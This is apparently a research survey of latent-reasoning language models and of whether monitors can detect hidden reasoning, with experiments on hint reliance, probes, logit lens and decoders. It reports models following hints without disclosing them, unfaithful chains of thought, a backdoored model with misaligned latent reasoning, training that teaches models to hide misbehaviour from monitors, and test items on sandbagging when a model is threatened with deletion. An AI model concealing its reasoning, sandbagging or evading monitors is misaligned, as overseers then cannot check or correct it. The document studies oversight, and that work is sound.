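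The ceiling is higher than it first appears, though, because the surviving tokens keep their exact probabilities, and a model could in principle store information in the decimal places. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up on the Alignment Forum, reports that the model still performs well with only the top token at each position, which leaves less room for storing information this way. It attributes most of the performance loss that Engels and colleagues saw under such tight limits to the sampling procedure. It also describes a few rare cases that complicate this finding. Average scores would hide such cases, and Engels and colleagues say the search for problems on which the restriction fails is still open work.

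The surviving tokens also have to make sense to a reader. Engels and colleagues took 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and compared the tokens in each round with the text the model finally produced. They counted a token as interpretable if it matched the final token at its position or at one up to ten places away, or was among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to one of those. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of tokens were interpretable even in the earliest rounds. With the top-eight rule, many were not, especially in later rounds, when the model has nearly settled on one token but the rule still keeps seven others. Those seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The case that the vectors are readable therefore depends on the threshold version.

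The matching rule is fairly loose. A token counts as a match if it resembles any of 21 final tokens, so a common word such as "the" will often match by chance. But the main finding seems sound. Most of what DiffusionGemma passes from round to round, at least on ordinary chat prompts, is predictions of the words it will write.

### A dispute about what counts as readable

Redwood Research still classes DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model. By its standard, a readable point has to output tokens whose meanings come from training on human text, and that training never includes weighted mixtures of embeddings as inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had taken the opposite view, reasoning that a mixture of tokens is still made of tokens and should stay readable as long as nobody trains the model to use it differently, although there would be more to read.

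Redwood also wants a figure that a company can calculate before training a model, partly because it hopes companies will report depth publicly. The 1.1 figure doesn't meet that requirement because it depends on experiments with the finished model. Redwood thinks such experiments are worthwhile but unlikely to replace written reasoning fully, and expects them to work less well on larger models. It seems reasonable to keep both numbers, since the high one describes what the design permits and the low one describes what Engels and colleagues found this model doing.

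Neither number measures how well a model uses its depth. According to Redwood, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra's ability to solve 40-minute maths problems is due in large part to better use of a similar depth. Depth also doesn't measure how much each step does. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, a long series of steps that only rescales 16 numbers adds thousands to the total, which Redwood considers a flaw in its own measure.

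### How much a monitor can learn

Depth is only a proxy for what overseers care about, so Engels and colleagues also tested both models on the publicly available part of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations. Monitors did about equally well with the two models.

Only six of the twelve data sets gave usable results. Five of the others failed because at least one of the models barely reacted to the change in its prompt, and one failed because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The six failures included the two data sets most relevant to deception. In one, a model might pretend to have read a chart that the testers had removed. In the other, it might answer badly on purpose because it had been threatened with deletion if it showed dangerous knowledge. The six usable data sets concern hints, sycophancy and routes to a solution, and are weak evidence about a model with something to hide.

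Two confounders also bias the comparison, in opposite directions. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 in every evaluation. Longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so this should have lowered its score, which makes its equal score if anything more impressive. Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for length because developers can't set how long either model thinks. On the other hand, DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many canvases. Each finished canvas is fixed text that the next one builds on, so over a long answer the model reasons much as an ordinary one does. A problem that it solves within a single canvas might be harder to monitor, but the study didn't test this. Future models with larger canvases could do much more of their reasoning within a single canvas.

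### A digit that disappears

One small experiment shows what could go missing within a canvas. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence similar to Fibonacci's, in which earlier terms determine each new one, but to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. Take a sequence that begins 5, 8 and adds the last two terms each time. The next terms are 13, 21 and 34, so the model should write

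$$5,\quad 8,\quad 1\text{Gold},\quad 21,\quad 34.$$

The model needs the 13 to compute 21 and 34, but it isn't allowed to include the 13 in the final text. DiffusionGemma often solved this kind of problem by putting a 3 in the canvas, working out the later terms, and replacing the 3 with "Gold" once those terms had settled. It therefore used the digit in its reasoning without showing it in the final text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, couldn't do the task without a chain of thought.

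DiffusionGemma didn't always manage it either. Sometimes "Gold" rose to second or third place among its guesses but never reached the top, perhaps because confident early choices are hard for the model to undo. The evidence that the later terms depended on the 3 is how the guesses changed from round to round. This is less conclusive than removing the 3 and checking whether those terms go wrong. A reader loses nothing in this case because the prompt explains what "Gold" replaces, but there would be no such explanation if a model used placeholders of its own.

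An overseer who kept the guesses from every round would have seen the 3, so the hidden step is recoverable in DiffusionGemma. But the monitor has to read up to 48 versions of each canvas instead of one, which Engels and colleagues warn would make monitoring much more expensive.

The record of the rounds can also show how the reasoning affected the answer, which may not be clear from the finished text. In one example, the model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. It switched between one-digit and two-digit answers, settled on 9, and then changed it to 8 as it filled in the reasoning. Someone reading only the final text might think the reasoning was a justification added afterwards, when it had corrected the answer. The record should also help identify explanations that were added afterwards. If an answer settles in the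 first round and the explanation takes ten more, the explanation probably didn't produce the answer.

This order can be reconstructed only in coarse steps. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tracked when DiffusionGemma committed to each token on 686 prompts and found only a partial tendency to work from left to right. The model typically committed to 13 to 26 tokens of content at once, and the record doesn't show any order within each group.

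Even a complete record would show only the states the model passed through. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a canvas that reads "The answer is 8" in one round and "The answer is 7" in the next. The record shows that the best guess changed, but the reason lies in the pass between the two rounds. An ordinary chain of thought often includes the reason, because it imitates the way people explain themselves. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, the ability to read the intermediate states, from algorithmic transparency, the ability to tell from those states how the model reached its output. They found good evidence of variable transparency and describe algorithmic transparency as harder for diffusion models. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* nevertheless cites their paper for the claim that readable vectors preserve the model's "algorithmic transparency",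 a stronger claim than the paper makes.

### What the result depends on

Engels and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to latent reasoning in general. DiffusionGemma's vectors are built by mixing word embeddings, so they tend to represent things that have names. Nothing keeps Coconut's latent states close to word embeddings, and restricting them to a few likely tokens might well severely impair such a model.

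Training also affects how readable a model's intermediate steps are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a diffusion model's steps to be readable because developers usually train each one directly to produce human text. Rewards for correct final answers also encourage the model to make its intermediate states useful for later rounds, whether or not a person could follow them. After DiffusionGemma learned to remove noise from text, its developers gave it some training of this kind, using reinforcement learning to improve its answers and cut the number of rounds it needed. But the whole conversion from Gemma 4 used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training, and Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount of outcome-based training could make the vectors much more opaque.

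To test this, they suggest fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to reason strategically between rounds while keeping that reasoning out of its final answer. Researchers would then know that some reasoning was hidden, and could check whether the restriction and the monitors reveal it.

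## Detecting reliance on a hint when the reasoning is not written

Experimenters can influence a model in a known way by adding a hint to the question that suggests an answer. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint affected it, and the experimenter can check whether a monitor that saw only the hinted version would have noticed. Researchers first used this test on written reasoning and found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) used it to compare models that write out their reasoning with models that reason in latent states.

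### The hint test on written reasoning

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the test to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that suggestions in a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, shifted models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young repeated their experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question unaided. It then got the same question with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, for instance a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed answer from an earlier conversation, or an answer key left in the question's metadata. If the answer moved to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence, and a second AI model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged it:

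$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose chain acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints it used and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged fewer than 2% of the hints they used. In Young's own tests, rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and DeepSeek-R1's was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. A Redwood Research post covering thirty models, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, also didn't reproduce the 39% with a recent model as judge, but it came close with Claude 3 Opus, a judge from an earlier generation. The rates therefore depend a good deal on the judge.

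The same post reports that all thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because models sometimes solve a problem on a second attempt without needing the hint. Excluding questions that a model ever got right unaided still left a gap of 19 points. A plausible reason is that a model can usually write a sound argument for a right answer, so it has less need to mention in its chain of thought where the answer came from.

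Researchers disagree somewhat about how much such omissions matter. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can leave out a hint and still be faithful, in which case it is incomplete but not false. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the chain as a scratchpad and suggests that most safety analyses don't need it to record every influence. How hard a hint is to use also seems to matter. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found that 11 models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but followed hints at close to the baseline rate when using them required computation. This agrees with what Emmons and colleagues found earlier, that models struggle to hide reasoning they need to write down.

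Even so, a chain of thought is an imperfect record. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used nine models' internal vectors to estimate when each had settled on its answer. In only 61.9% of steps, the estimate and the written text agreed about whether the model had reached its answer. Most of the mismatches they detected came after the model appeared to have settled, while it went on writing what looked like deliberation. A fair test of latent reasoning should therefore compare it with the information monitors actually get from written reasoning, which is far from complete.

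### Four models and a hint that is right

Ferreira and colleagues made four kinds of model from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One kind answers immediately, one writes out its steps, and the other two reason in six latent states before answering.

The first latent design is CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train by having one network do each problem in two ways. As the teacher, it works from a written solution. As the student, it produces latent states instead. Training then pulls the student's vectors towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", by minimising

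$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right|,$$

where $h^l$ is the vector at layer $l$ and $M$ is the number of layers. Nothing in this objective specifies what any particular latent state should contain. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, therefore class CODI as weakly supervised.

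They class the other design, SIM-CoT, as strongly supervised. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a decoder that learns to regenerate each written step from the matching latent state, which is the generative reconstruction described in the first section. The paper discards the decoder when the model is in use, to save computation, but also recommends it as a way to turn each latent step into something a person can read, so an overseer could keep it. Comparing SIM-CoT with CODI therefore tests whether training for decodability helps a monitor.

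The tasks were grade-school maths problems from GSM8k and commonsense questions from a set called ECQA. The hint was a remark by the user, who thinks the answer is such-and-such but would like to hear the model's view. Unlike Young's hints, it was always right. If a hint is wrong, a monitor hardly needs to read anything, because a model that gives the same wrong answer almost certainly got it from the hint. (The latent models hit on a random wrong hint by chance less than 1% of the time in maths and less than 10% on the commonsense questions.) A right answer is ambiguous, since the model might have reached it anyway. Ferreira and colleagues therefore ran each question with and without the hint and defined reliance as

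$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_{\text{hint}} \neq \hat{y}_{\text{no hint}} \text{ and } \hat{y}_{\text{hint}} = \text{the hinted answer},\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. Suppose the question is how long Carmen spent on her puzzles, and the user suggests 70 minutes. A model that says 65 without the suggestion and 70 with it has relied on the hint. A model that says 70 both times hasn't. The monitor sees only the second run, in which both models say 70.

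*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) warns that in tests of this sort the target outcome may occur without the hint having caused it. The paired runs largely address this problem, particularly because the models always chose their most probable next token, which removes random variation. But any extra sentence might have changed a small model's answer from wrong to right, in which case the label would be misleading.

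The models also had to learn to use the hint. As released, CODI did worse at maths when the user's hint was present, scoring 30.7% instead of 55.5%, and SIM-CoT's score also fell. Ferreira and colleagues trained all four kinds of model further on a mixture of hinted and unhinted questions, until the models scored above 93% with the hint and about as well as before without it. The researchers saved versions during training to compare the models at different rates of reliance on the hint.

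### How well the monitors did

The simplest monitor flags every answer that matches the hint. Another gives Qwen3-14B instructions and the written chain to read. The rest are trained on labelled examples of reliance. Some of these are language models that read the question, the answer and any other available text, and one is a probe that reads the vectors at the answer's tokens. For the latent models, the other text can come from SIM-CoT's decoder or from the logit lens, which lists the ten vocabulary tokens that each latent state most resembles.

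Ferreira and colleagues score monitors by AUROC, the probability that a random case of reliance gets a higher score than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. For a monitor that only says yes or no,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{hit rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{2}.$$

The simplest monitor never misses a case of reliance, because reliance requires an answer that matches the hint, but it raises many false alarms. It scored 0.58 on the model that writes out its maths, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of 84%.

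The table gives average scores for the probe and the trained text monitors. The first number in each pair is the score on questions like those the monitor was trained on, and the second is the score on a different dataset of the same general kind (SVAMP for maths, SIQA for commonsense). The first numbers come from subtracting the reported change from the reported second score, so they may be off by 0.01.

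| Model | What the monitor reads | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Answer | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| | Vectors at the answer | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Chain and answer | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| | Vectors at the answer | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| | Logit lens and answer | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
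| | Vectors at the answer | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.62 |
| | Logit lens and answer | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| | Decoder's text and answer | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| | Vectors at the answer | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

The probe was the best monitor in most settings, and in maths it did about equally well on all four kinds of model. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the overseer's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written. That seems right for a developer, who can read the vectors. But for an outside overseer who sees only text, the score in maths would fall from 0.92 with a written chain to 0.81 with a latent model's bare answer.

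A monitor can score well without finding any trace of copying in the reasoning. In maths, a monitor given only the question and answer scored 0.87 on the model that does no intermediate reasoning. That model solves only about a quarter of the problems unaided, so the monitor has presumably learned to flag correct answers to problems that are too hard for it. The probes may use a similar signal. Their decisions depended mostly on the vectors at the answer itself, so a good score doesn't mean that they found a trace of copying in the reasoning either.

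Probes also have an advantage over text monitors when models write out their reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested three such models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. A probe applied before the model had written anything predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain. A probe applied after the chain did better than GPT-5-nano. However, they had removed the chains that openly mentioned the hint, so GPT-5-nano was tested only on the cases that are hardest to spot by reading. A probe could also often recover *which* option the hint had pointed to even when the model hadn't followed it, so finding the hint in the vectors doesn't show that the model relied on it.

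### Why written maths gives the hint away

Written reasoning helped the monitor on maths questions but not on commonsense ones. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to how often the chain contradicts the answer. In one maths example, the model worked out that 20 − 4 = 16 and 16/20 × 100 = 80, then gave the hinted answer, 60. The chain never mentions the hint, but the mismatch between the working and the answer is visible. In maths, the answer contradicted the last written step 79% of the time when the model relied on the hint, compared with 4% when it didn't.

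A monitor that did nothing except flag these contradictions would have an AUROC of about

$$\frac{1 + 0.79 - 0.04}{2} \approx 0.88,$$

which is also what Qwen3-14B scored. So the contradictions may account for nearly everything that it got from the chain. The chain is unfaithful in these cases, since it omits the reason for the answer, and yet a monitor can use it. This is METR's point in miniature.

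Commonsense questions rarely produce such contradictions, because several answers are easy to defend. One ECQA question asks what a man with a lot on his plate would have a lot of, and the options include headaches, failure and stress. The model can write a plausible sentence to support whichever option the user suggests. Ferreira and colleagues counted a mismatch when the chain of thought never mentioned the chosen option. This happened in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of cases where it did not. The same calculation gives an AUROC of only 0.60.

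To check the explanation, they created mismatches by replacing the model's chain with one from a random other question in every commonsense case where the model had relied on the hint. The text monitor's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which confirms that the monitor can use mismatches when they exist. But 0.82 is surprisingly low, given that the substituted chains were about other questions. Some of the weakness on commonsense questions may therefore come from the monitor, and a more capable one might extract more information from the original chains.

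### A decoder that repeats one sentence

In maths, text from SIM-CoT's decoder raised the score for monitoring a latent model only from 0.81 to 0.83, although it should have given the monitor something like a written chain of thought to read. Applying the logit lens to the same model's latent states raised the score to 0.89, so the states contained useful information that the decoder's text left out.

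Each line of the decoder's maths looks reasonable on its own, but the steps don't always lead to the model's answer. In one problem, James delivers 600 newspapers, 198 to District A and 209 to District C, and the question is how many go to District B. The model gave the hinted answer, 193, which is correct. The decoded reasoning begins with "1980 − 198 = 1710", which is irrelevant and wrong, and none of its six steps arrives at 193. In another problem, the decoder printed "4 × 0.5 = 2" five times.

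The decoder failed completely on the commonsense questions. When asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the model answered Fort Knox, as the user had suggested, but the decoder translated all six latent states into variations on a sentence about people going on vacation in a house. It produced the same sentence for questions about where to buy fish and about finding a snake on a mountain. The logit lens did little better, mostly producing fragments of words.

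The collapse may be due to a lack of training data. Ferreira and colleagues trained the commonsense version of SIM-CoT themselves on about 7,600 examples, while the maths version, which Wei and colleagues released, was trained on 385,000. The latent states may also have contained little worth decoding, since Cui and colleagues, among others, have found that latent models can often do without them on question-answering tasks. The decoder might do better with more data, or on a task that requires the states.

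Even a perfect decoder could miss every case in which the model took the answer from the user, because the decoder learns to print the steps of a worked solution. This is the leaked answer key problem from the first section.

The stronger supervision also did not make the model easier to probe. The probe on SIM-CoT matched the one on CODI in maths, but it scored 0.78 on the commonsense questions, against 0.91 for CODI, and only 0.53 on the unfamiliar set, barely better than guessing. One small base model is too little evidence to conclude that step-by-step supervision caused the lower scores. But these results don't support the idea that training a model's states to be decodable also makes its behaviour easier to monitor.

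### Could latent reasoning be easier to interpret?

Some people argue that latent reasoning could eventually be better for oversight than long written chains. They expect written reasoning to become unreadable anyway as training intensifies. The same network writes both the chain and the answer, so rewarding certain kinds of answer can change how it writes the chain, even if nobody scores the chain. This pressure might affect latent states less, because they look nothing like output text. And if one latent state represents a whole thought, someone interpreting it can study a single vector instead of dozens of tokens whose meanings depend on one another.

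Some evidence suggests that latent states can be readable. Shen and colleagues describe CODI's reasoning as transparent because they could decode intermediate results from it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete worked solutions in the latent states of CODI and Coconut models. On maths problems, where the models did need their latent states, the researchers found the expected solution for 65% to 93% of the problems that the models got right.

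An overseer may not need to decode the latent states. Ramjee's *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes a Coconut-style model with a backdoor that makes its latent reasoning misaligned while more than 91% of its outputs remain moral. Probes trained on cases where the misbehaviour was visible also detected it when the outputs looked fine, and the signal was strongest in the early latent states. Such probes could alert an overseer to misbehaviour, though they don't reveal what the model was reasoning about.

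The argument's weak point is its assumption that each state holds only one thought. Hao and colleagues thought that a Coconut state could hold several candidate steps at once, and separating them may be harder than reading a long text. Decoding has also succeeded mostly on arithmetic that the models did correctly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the expected solution less often when the answer was wrong, but overseers are usually most interested in cases where the reasoning did not go as expected.

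These experiments did not test the claim that latent states would be better protected from training pressure, because nobody trained the models to evade a monitor. The models learned to follow a hint, with no reward for concealing it. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor taught models to hide misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and other work in which probes on internal vectors were vulnerable to similar attacks. Reinforcement learning on a frontier model could unintentionally create pressure to evade a monitor.

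The probes had other advantages that a real overseer wouldn't have. They were trained on over a thousand examples labelled for the behaviour they had to detect. A developer looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour has no such labels. They were also tested on only one kind of hint, in one wording, in a model with about a billion parameters. The tests did not include recurrent-depth models, the design Astra reportedly uses. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that future latent models could reserve some states for direct supervision aimed at monitoring. A developer who did this would be training the model on what its monitor reads, and would need to check that the rest of the reasoning hadn't moved to the other states.

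## Training hidden reasoning steps so that a decoder can recover them in words

A developer could train all of a model's latent states to be readable, rather than reserving a few for monitoring. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that this would also make models reason better. They propose maximising the mutual information between each latent state and the matching step of a written solution. If good performance depends on readable states, as they claim, developers have a commercial reason to keep latent reasoning readable and needn't give up capability for oversight. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and its impact statement says that the approach will "ensure that latent thought processes remain auditable" and discourage deceptive reasoning. The experiments behind this claim used small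 models on school maths and logic puzzles, and none of the models had an incentive to conceal its reasoning.

### Why training on answers alone fails

Chen and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 that had already learned to write out solutions. They gave it six latent states between the question and the answer, and trained it on GSM8k-Aug, an expanded version of GSM8k with about 385,000 problems. They scored only the answer $y$:

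$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_i \mid x, L, y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the question and $L$ stands for the latent states. The model got 18.3% of problems right. A model trained to answer immediately got 18.7%, and one that wrote out its steps got 43.1%, so the latent states were no help at all.

To find out why, they measured the gradient at each state, which shows how strongly the answer's loss pushes training to change that state:

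$$\mathcal{G}(t) = \left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}}{\partial L_t}\right\|_2.$$

The gradient was large at the first state and weak at the other five. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the first state as a shortcut and never learned to divide the work among all six. The gradients alone don't prove this. The first state affects the answer both directly and through every later state, so it would probably have the largest gradient even in a chain that worked well. But the accuracy is what one would expect if the later states contributed nothing.

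During training, the states also drifted away from the region occupied by the embeddings of written reasoning. This could matter because GPT-2's layers learned to process vectors that represent words, and may be less able to use vectors unlike those they were trained on.

Answer-only training failed in the same way with a larger model and on a different task. On the maths problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 33.8% with latent states, 33.0% without them and 60.2% with written reasoning. On ProntoQA, a set of puzzles that require applying a chain of logical rules, GPT-2 scored 78.6% with or without latent states.

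Wei and colleagues had found a related failure in Coconut, even though its training does use written steps. When they increased the number of latent states from four to five, training sometimes collapsed, and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. In a failed run, the states had become almost identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them instead of 28.3. They still represented numbers but had lost nearly all trace of the operators. Without knowing whether to add or subtract 180 and 60, for example, a model can't get much further.

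### Replacing written steps one at a time

Chen and colleagues next tried Coconut's staged training. One of their example problems shows how it works. Out of 600 employees, 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus. How many got neither? The reference solution has four steps:

$$600 \times \tfrac{30}{100} = 180,\qquad 600 \times \tfrac{10}{100} = 60,\qquad 180 + 60 = 240,\qquad 600 - 240 = 360.$$

In the first stage, the model produces a latent state in place of the first step, and then has to write the other three steps and the answer. In the second stage, latent states replace the first two steps, and by the fourth only the answer, 360, is left to write. Each stage lasts for three passes through the training data. At stage $k$ the loss is

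$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stage-}k} = -\sum_{j=k+1}^{T}\log P(S_j \mid L_{\leq k}, S_{k+1}, \ldots, S_{j-1}),$$

where $S_j$ is the $j$th written step, $T$ is the number of steps, and $L_{\leq k}$ stands for the latent states that have replaced the first $k$ of them.

The second step uses only numbers from the question, but the third needs the 180. If the first latent state doesn't contain it, the model has to work it out again, so training favours states that do contain it. Minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the latent states and the steps still to come. But the loss doesn't require a state to record how the model got its result, so a first state that held 180 and no trace of the 30% would still give the later steps what they need.

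Staged training raised accuracy to 31.2%, but the gradual schedule was not enough by itself. When Chen and colleagues added latent states in stages but removed the written steps from the loss, accuracy stayed at 18.7%. They also reset part of the optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the network. It keeps running averages of past gradients, and at the start of a new stage these averages describe the old task. Chen and colleagues cleared them at every stage, and without this step accuracy reached only 24.7%.

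Staged training reached 97.4% on ProntoQA, compared with 80.8% for written reasoning. Coconut had a similar advantage on ProsQA. The latent states were not trained to be readable in either case.

### Tying each state to its own step

To make a state record the step it replaces, Chen and colleagues compared two additions to the staged loss. The first, geometric compression, penalises the squared distance between the state and the average embedding of the step's tokens, $e_{S_t}$:

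$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GC}} = \|L_t - e_{S_t}\|_2^2.$$

Accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.2%. Part of the problem is that an average ignores order. "600 − 240 = 360" and "360 − 240 = 600" contain the same tokens, so they have the same average, although only the first is true. To measure the effect, the researchers gave a model the exact averages from the reference solution in place of latent states. Its accuracy was 41.2%, lower than that of the model that had to write the steps itself, even though the averages came from correct solutions and the last one usually included the answer.

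But 41.2% is also far above 23.2%, so most of the damage must have come from trying to hit these targets, not from the targets themselves. A plausible reason is that squared distance favors states that fall between the possible targets. If the model is unsure whether the next step is an addition or a subtraction, the safest state is halfway between the two averages, which represents neither operation well.

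The other addition is generative reconstruction, and its loss comes from SIM-CoT. Wei and colleagues give a decoder one latent state $z_k$ and train it to write the matching step, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j}\log p_\phi(y_{k,j} \mid z_k, y_{k,<j}),$$

where $y_{k,j}$ is the $j$th token of step $k$. Chen and colleagues write the same quantity for a single step as

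$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GR}} = -\log D_\psi(S_t \mid L_t).$$

Their decoder, $D_\psi$, is another copy of GPT-2. It is given neither the question nor the other states. Its errors pass back through it into the latent state, so training adjusts the reasoning model as well as the decoder. The full objective at stage $k$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{stage-}k} + \lambda\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{GR}}(L_1, S_1) + \cdots + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GR}}(L_k, S_k)\big],$$

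with $\lambda = 1$. In the second stage of the employee problem, the decoder has to write "600 × 30/100 = 180" from the first latent state alone and "600 × 10/100 = 60" from the second, while the main model carries on with "180 + 60 = 240".

The link with mutual information is the variational bound from the first section, applied to each step:

$$I(L_t; S_t) = H(S_t) - H(S_t \mid L_t) \;\geq\; H(S_t) - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{GR}}].$$

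As before, $H(S_t)$ is fixed, so a lower loss raises the guaranteed minimum. But training improves both the state and the decoder, and the loss doesn't show how much of the gain came from the state.

The decoder may also do some of the arithmetic itself, because during training it is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. When it predicts the 60 in "600 × 10/100 = 60", it already has "600 × 10/100 =", and a copy of GPT-2 trained on hundreds of thousands of such equations can often work out the answer. The state therefore needs to supply the 600, the 10 and the operation, but not necessarily the 60. A simpler decoder avoids this problem. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear map can reconstruct written steps from latent vectors with high fidelity. A linear map can't multiply two numbers stored in a vector, so the vector must already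 contain the result.

### How much the decoder loss helps

With reconstruction added to staged training, GPT-2 solved 34.9% of problems using one latent vector per step and 39.1% using two, which is 3.7 and 7.9 points more than with staged training alone. Clearing the optimiser's averages added 6.5 points, well above the smaller of these gains, so an accuracy difference of a few points between two of these models could easily have causes other than how much information their states contain.

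Accuracy rose as the researchers used more vectors. With one vector for every token of the written solution, it approached the accuracy of written reasoning but didn't exceed it. At that point the latent chain is as long as the text it replaces, so it loses the advantage of being shorter, which is what makes latent reasoning attractive.

Chen and colleagues tested reconstruction only with GPT-2 on maths. Their checks with Llama and on ProntoQA covered answer-only training, and the ProntoQA checks also covered staged training, but neither included the decoder loss they recommend. Wei and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. On GPT-2, they raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% they measured for written reasoning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they raised CODI's accuracy from 61.1% to 64.1%, still well below the 71.7% for written reasoning.

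The benefit depends heavily on the method that the decoder is added to. On GPT-2, the decoder raised Coconut's score by 8.2 points but CODI's by only 0.6, from 42.0%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that CODI's states are often readable anyway, so the small gain doesn't show that unreadable states work just as well. But a developer can get nearly all of the performance without adding a decoder or training for readability, which weakens the commercial argument for doing so.

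Using a decoder larger than the model can reduce the model's accuracy. When Wei and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a decoder of the same size, accuracy rose from 52.7% without a decoder to 56.1%. With decoders of 3 and 8 billion parameters, it fell to 50.4% and 50.0%. The researchers suggest that a decoder built from the same model shares its way of representing things, while a larger one has to learn an unfamiliar format.

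*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends that idea by training one model both to reason in latent states and to explain them in words. When given those states and an instruction to explain them, the model writes out the steps without being able to see the question. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained in a single stage, adding the explanation loss raised accuracy on GSM8k only from 34.0% to 35.0%. A two-stage version, which first tied each state to a single written step and later trained the model to explain all its states together, reached 42.5%. Removing the step-by-step loss from the first stage lowered this to 38.0%. As in Chen and colleagues' results, the order of training matters at least as much as whether there is a decoder. The same model scored 64.1% when it wrote out its reasoning, but it needed more than 150 tokens per question, compared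 with six latent states.

### Do good answers depend on readable states?

These experiments support the modest claim that training states to be decodable can help small models learn to reason in vectors. Chen and colleagues make the much stronger claim that decodability is "a functional prerequisite for performance" and that the information in the latent chain strictly limits how well a model can reason. If this were true in general, a model with unreadable latent states could never be very capable, and an overseer would have much less to fear from latent reasoning.

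Their evidence comes from an instrument they call the Unified Latent Probe. They froze each trained model and collected its latent states along with the matching written steps. They then pooled the states from all the models and trained one decoder to regenerate the steps. For a step with tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_M$, the probe's loss is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P(w_j \mid z_t, w_{<j}),$$

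where $z_t$ is a linear transformation of the latent state. All the models face the same written steps, so a lower loss means a higher guaranteed minimum of mutual information. The main probe was built on GPT-2, and the researchers got the same ranking of models when they repeated the test with two simpler designs.

The table lists each model's accuracy with its loss on one of the simpler probes, a small transformer. Chen and colleagues give only one loss for the staged model with reconstruction, so the table shows it next to both accuracies.

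| How GPT-2 learned its latent states | Accuracy | Probe loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Staged, with reconstruction | 34.9% (one vector), 39.1% (two) | 0.375 |
| Staged | 31.2% | 0.722 |
| Answer only, with reconstruction | 18.2% | 0.775 |
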